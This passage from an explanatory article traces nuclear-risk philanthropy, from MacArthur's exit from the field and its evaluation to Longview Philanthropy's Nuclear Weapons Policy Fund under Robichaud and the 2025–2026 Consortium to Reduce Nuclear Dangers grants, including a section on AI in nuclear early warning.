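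There was also no nuclear war in the decades before MacArthur entered the field, so by his argument any grant would count as a success. ORS Impact was more careful. It noted that two of MacArthur's own measures of stability, the numbers of nuclear weapons and nuclear-armed states, had not changed much, but it could not connect either one to the grants.

The evaluation does support Robichaud's more modest claim. ORS Impact called a gain "palliative" if it slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if it kept things from getting worse and "transformative" if it made them better. Most of the gains it found in diplomacy and in Congress were palliative, and a few were stabilizing. For example, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal (the JCPOA), MacArthur paid for work to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee explained that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death".

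These are the avoided or delayed harms that Robichaud had in mind. But ORS Impact found them, largely by asking officials what help they had received and whether they had used it. MacArthur's board therefore had evidence of them, but this did not save the program, because its goals required a transformation.

ORS Impact did not recommend leaving, either. It suggested clearer goals, closer coordination among grantees and more effort to involve the public, and it listed opportunities for further work. The MacArthur Foundation itself warns against treating the evaluation as a judgment on the wider field or on grantees in general. The findings gave MacArthur good reason to give up its bet on fissile material, but much less reason to give up nuclear grants altogether, since it had made such grants for decades without that goal.

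The time limit only partly explains why MacArthur's nuclear program ended when it did. The program ended earlier than the foundation had originally planned, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Staff changes may also have contributed. MacArthur got a new president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who directed the nuclear program, left in 2020 to lead the Ploughshares Fund.

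MacArthur's history is also a reason for patience, since no grant plan could have set a deadline for the collapse of the Soviet Union. In a 2024 conversation, *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Benedict, Platz and Schlater described the Nunn-Lugar program as one of the biggest policy successes to which the foundation had contributed. They traced it to years of support for scholars who wrote about security through cooperation, and to meetings where these experts talked with members of Congress.

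Robichaud's approach still needs a check, because a funder who never asks for results may never learn that a grantee is useless. One reasonable check, suggested by the evaluators' interviews, is for the funder to ask officials regularly whether they have used a grantee's work, without expecting the world to become safer each year.

MacArthur left the field gradually, setting aside about $30 million for final grants, of which $12.8 million went to ten organizations it considered essential to the field. By mid-2024 nearly half of them had found at least some replacement money, though most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees reported that women and people of color new to the field were the first to leave.

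### The first grant and an uncertain budget

Longview made its first nuclear grant before Robichaud started full-time, committing $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security institute in Washington. Most of the money was for developing and promoting policies on which weapons governments buy and how they deploy them, intended to make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship to train newcomers and a pilot project to calculate the effects of nuclear weapons in a way that more experts would accept.

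Harris explained that the council focused on the most extreme danger, a war involving the United States and its allies, Russia or China. It also made concrete proposals and had good contacts in the American government and abroad. The council's focus differed from MacArthur's concern with fissile material and was close to Robichaud's view that the field had neglected the largest arsenals.

Robichaud and a co-lead, whom Longview was still looking for, would be responsible for later grants. Longview wanted someone whose skills would complement his, preferably from the effective altruism movement, and considered a strong understanding of longtermism crucial. Harris gave no fixed budget but expected Longview could fund about $10 million of grants if the two found enough good ones, and considerably more if the early work went well.

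Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had interviewed Robichaud about the field in 2014. In April 2022 it recommended $500,000 over two years for his grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022). This was a twentieth of the sum Harris had mentioned.

In June 2022, Toma estimated that MacArthur's departure would leave a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because she expected Longview to provide $10 million of the missing $15 million. But Harris had offered the $10 million as rough guidance for the program's first grants and had not promised it every year.

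In December 2022 Longview added a note to its announcement saying that the amount was now "to be determined" while it looked for new funders. The note did not mention FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed the month before and brought down its charitable arm, the Future Fund. The Future Fund had given Longview $15 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. It had been expected to supply about $10 million a year for nuclear work. The collapse ended that plan two months after Robichaud started full-time.

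## Leading Longview's nuclear program, 2022 to 2026

With the FTX money gone, Robichaud had to find other donors while he built the program. He manages the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund with Matthew Gentzel, a program officer. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, Gentzel previously did policy research at OpenAI, worked as an analyst at the US Defense Department and was a research director at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government.

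Robichaud started as a program officer and co-lead. By November 2024 he was the program's director, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024). Longview wrote on the EA Forum that it hired more staff in late 2025 and entered 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and six AI grantmakers.

Robichaud used podcasts to reach people who had not thought about nuclear weapons for years. In August 2023, while *Oppenheimer* was in cinemas, he discussed the film and the history behind it on a podcast whose host had once worked for Longview as a media consultant. He also appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in an episode titled *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons*, which covered the basics of deterrence and inspections and what ordinary citizens can do. In October 2025, Longview held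 a two-day, closed-door summit in New Jersey for the very rich, including signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth.

### The strategy he started with

Soon after joining full-time, Robichaud described Longview's plans on the podcast Hear This Idea. He wanted to fund research on what was driving nuclear risk, new approaches to arms control and to the most dangerous weapons, and efforts to strengthen the norm against nuclear use. He thought governments and nonprofits had been slow to adjust to changes in politics and technology, and that good research would identify where money could do the most and which developments people had exaggerated and could safely ignore.

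He considered some weapons especially risky because of how they work, regardless of their explosive power. They may leave leaders less time to decide, require more people to have launch authority, or look the same whether they carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. He said that Russia, China and the United States were starting to field such weapons.

His example was the nuclear-armed cruise missile, which flies low and can turn toward any of several targets. An officer who sees a launch cannot tell where the missile is going or what it carries. It might be a conventional strike or a nuclear attack meant to kill the country's leaders. If the government assumes the worst, it may answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, but if it waits to find out, it may lose the people who could order a response.

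Former US defense secretary William Perry and former Pentagon official Andy Weber had made a similar case in *The Washington Post* in 2015, urging Obama to cancel a new nuclear cruise missile. Weber later joined the Council on Strategic Risks, which received Longview's first nuclear grant. The Air Force kept the missile because it lets bombers strike from beyond the reach of modern air defenses.

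Its supporters can also point out that militaries have had both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles for decades, and nobody has yet mistaken a conventional one for a nuclear attack and fired back. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. But that missile was unarmed and the two countries were at peace. Robichaud worries about nuclear powers that are already in a serious crisis or at war, and there have been few such cases to learn from.

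He also worried about weapons that can find and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces, and about missile defenses. A government that fears losing its arsenal may build more weapons, let more people launch them or plan to decide faster whether to use them. American defenses were too weak to pose this threat to Russia or China. They had few interceptors, which succeeded about half the time in tests that the military had planned in advance.

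But China's planners had to allow for much better American interceptors later. Robichaud thought this was a big part of why China had expanded its arsenal from around 200 weapons to around 400, with about 1,000 expected within a decade. He worried that the United States would revive the idea of putting interceptors in space, which could start a contest to destroy satellites. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop space-based interceptors as part of the missile shield now called Golden Dome.

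The strategy was less definite about norms. Robichaud wanted people to see nuclear weapons as a threat to everyone's survival and not only as a matter of national security. He mentioned the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, and regional zones free of weapons of mass destruction. He saw Russia's threats over Ukraine as an opportunity to push back against nuclear blackmail.

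### Large arsenals and new ones

Robichaud thought the field had lost sight of the damage a state with a large arsenal could do, which is what sets nuclear weapons apart. If North Korea used one or two weapons, it would be devastating but would not threaten civilization the way a war between the United States and Russia or China could. Longview's appeal to donors, in Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, more bluntly describes a fragmented field that pursues many nonproliferation and disarmament goals when it should set strict priorities.

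The difference in scale between nuclear terrorism and nuclear war is the best argument for Longview's position. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* estimates that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people immediately and threaten billions more as agriculture collapsed. If a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people and a war between major powers 200 million, the bomb would have to be 2,000 times as likely as the war to cause the same expected number of deaths. The gap is wider for longtermists if civilization might never recover from the war.

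The two dangers may be linked, though this comparison treats them as separate. CGSR (2025), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warned in its summary of a workshop on the nuclear order that American allies in Europe and Asia increasingly doubt that the United States would defend them. If one of them builds a bomb, others may follow. In CGSR's view, such a cascade would destroy the nonproliferation system and greatly increase the risk of nuclear conflict and of terrorists getting nuclear material or even a weapon. If South Korea built a bomb, for instance, a war between the United States and China would involve one more nuclear-armed government.

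Former senior American officials from both parties worked on this problem for nearly a year in a task force organized by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, and its partners. In September 2025 they released a strategy for keeping both allies and adversaries from getting nuclear weapons, according to NTI (2026). Disputes over proliferation can also lead to war, as in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

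Robichaud's account of proliferation supports some of this. He told Hear This Idea that twenty-odd countries have the industry and nuclear plants to build a bomb, and that many hold back partly because a stronger ally has promised to protect them. He compared the promise to an IOU, which has value only as long as people believe it will be honored. The Nunn-Lugar program, his favorite example of success, was also largely aimed at nonproliferation.

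Robichaud objected to how much of the field's attention the older work took, not to the work itself. That is a reasonable argument for one fund to specialize, but it would be a poor rule for every funder to follow at once, because constant effort has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

### AI and early warning

Robichaud thought a little more spending could make the American early warning system much more reliable. The Pentagon had built it over the years by adding new equipment to old, and had compromised on reliability to save money, finish sooner or support conventional operations. One option was to launch many small, cheap satellites, so that losing a few would matter less, though he did not push for any one design.

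The Russian and Chinese systems worried him more, because outsiders know so little about them. If the United States understood the systems' limitations, it could avoid actions that Russian or Chinese officers might mistake for an attack.

AI could help officers interpret data from their sensors. However, people often cannot tell how an AI system reaches a conclusion, and these systems do worse when they have few examples to learn from. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to use simulations and exercises, which may differ from a real attack in ways the developers do not notice.

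The podcast's host recalled a story about a neural network that seemed to find tanks in photographs but had really learned to recognize cloudy days. The host admitted that the story may be partly legend, though such errors are common. Robichaud replied that they are acceptable in a system engineers can test and correct, but that a nuclear warning system might fail only once, with catastrophic results for humanity.

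He still expected AI to enter nuclear command and control "whether we try to prevent it or not". He thought armed forces would use it for everything else, come to depend on it and eventually see it as ordinary software.

If he is right, a promise to keep humans in charge deals with only part of the danger. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not address AI that sorts the evidence before a leader sees it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An officer whose system is nearly always right might be slower to doubt it, but a better system might not have produced the false alarm.

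The balance probably depends on what a military uses AI for. That month the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, announced a project on the subject with Longview's support. It planned research and wargames to identify uses of AI that could strengthen or undermine command and control. Robichaud said that everyone had heard the calls for more research and confidence-building, and that the institute stood out for its focus on concrete steps. The announcement did not give the size of the grant.

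### The fund in 2026

Longview now divides the fund's work into applied research, track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues, and training for experts who may go into government. It reasons that a small circle of officials and advisers shapes nuclear policy, so grants should reach those people. It also thinks researchers should have detailed proposals ready before a political opening appears, because there may be no time to write them afterwards. The Nunn-Lugar program is the model for preparing proposals early.

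The fund focuses mainly on new military technology, especially AI, and competition among the major powers. New START expired on February 5, 2026, five years after the extension that Robichaud had called for. This left the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since the 1970s, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, and the two governments were not negotiating a replacement. China was adding about 100 warheads a year. The fund pays for research on what arms control could look like now and how to get reluctant governments to discuss it.

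Most of these priorities follow from what Robichaud said in 2022, but changing public attitudes is no longer listed. Longview calls its work on technology "future-proofing nuclear deterrence", which is surprising because Robichaud considers deterrence prone to failure. The two positions are consistent, since if governments are going to rely on deterrence for decades, it is worth making it less likely to fail. People who want to abolish nuclear weapons would answer that this work makes the weapons seem permanent.

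Longview's grantmakers start by asking what would happen without their money and why a project might fail. They recommend a grant only if at least two members of the team consider it exceptional. They then give donors a written report with the strongest argument against the grant and numerical predictions of its effects, and Longview later checks on the results.

This partly solves the problem MacArthur's board had faced. A funder that has written down its predictions can judge a grant even if the world has become more dangerous. But it is much easier to check whether a grantee briefed the right officials than whether the briefing made war less likely.

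Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Longview sends the fund's reports only to donors. Longview said that keeping the reports private lets it support riskier or confidential projects. It has made more than 50 nuclear grants, and in 2025 it directed over $50 million across all its causes, but readers cannot work out the nuclear fund's annual spending from these figures. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose effective charities, accepts donations to the fund but does not recommend it, because it has not yet evaluated Longview's work on the fund.

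### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Longview estimates that less than half of the roughly $45 million philanthropists now spend on nuclear risk each year goes to the work most relevant to a catastrophe.

In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, Robichaud's former employer, organized a group of funders to raise more money for reducing nuclear dangers. Members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Longview was a founding member, along with Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and PAX sapiens, whose Open Nuclear Network had taken over the Datayo platform from N Square. An anonymous donor also contributed.

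If the other funders pay over the same two years as Carnegie, the consortium will provide about $5 million a year, a third of what Toma estimated MacArthur had given. Some of that money may not be new, since Carnegie and Longview were already making nuclear grants.

At the launch, Robichaud said that the consortium was attracting a new wave of philanthropists and that civil society had been "indispensable" to the successes of the first eighty years of the nuclear age. He had been more cautious in 2022, when he said that private groups often work at the margins of government policy or help to frame the issues.

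The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, of which about one in forty succeeded. In January 2026 the consortium chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million, and Longview helped fund ten of them, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy put the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that amount. This suggests that the field could use more money, although the funders decided which proposals were promising and were also trying to attract donors.

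The largest award, $680,000, went to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, for a series of wargames on what happens after a limited nuclear strike. The players will examine whether such a strike changes the outcome of a war and whether the fighting escalates. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that it gave $385,000 of the total, which left $295,000 for Longview and other funders. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so planners have little other evidence. Wargames can expose bad assumptions, but people may behave differently in a real war.

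Three projects, which together received a quarter of the money, deal with outer space. In 2022 Robichaud thought states were unlikely to station nuclear weapons in orbit, because a treaty forbids it and the weapons would not be especially effective against targets on Earth. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for a different purpose, to destroy satellites. Russia denied this.

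The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no procedure for inspecting satellites. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether anyone could verify that states obey the treaty, and the Council on Strategic Risks received $487,000 for international talks on strengthening it.

Another grant, of $473,500, pays the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre in London to estimate the size of China's nuclear program from public sources. China publishes very little about its arsenal, and U.S. officials cite its growth when they argue for more American weapons. An independent estimate that other researchers could check would be useful whether the true number is high or low.

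None of the 12 project titles mentions Iran, North Korea or terrorism, though Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, had said at the launch that the risk of proliferation had never been higher. Carnegie and Founders Pledge did give $440,000, without Longview, to Inter Mediate, a British group that works on crisis communication and arms control between nuclear rivals. Its project covers India and Pakistan as well as the United States and China.

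The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined the consortium in January 2026. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), the members opened their next call on April 2 and asked applicants to show how their activities could plausibly reduce risk. The call covered escalation, verification, and governance and expert training.

The call for proposals closed on May 29. Grants could range from $50,000 to $1 million, and the funders expected to announce their decisions in late autumn or winter, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*. In June, Carnegie Corporation changed its name to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, partly to reduce confusion, according to Ford (2026) in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name*.
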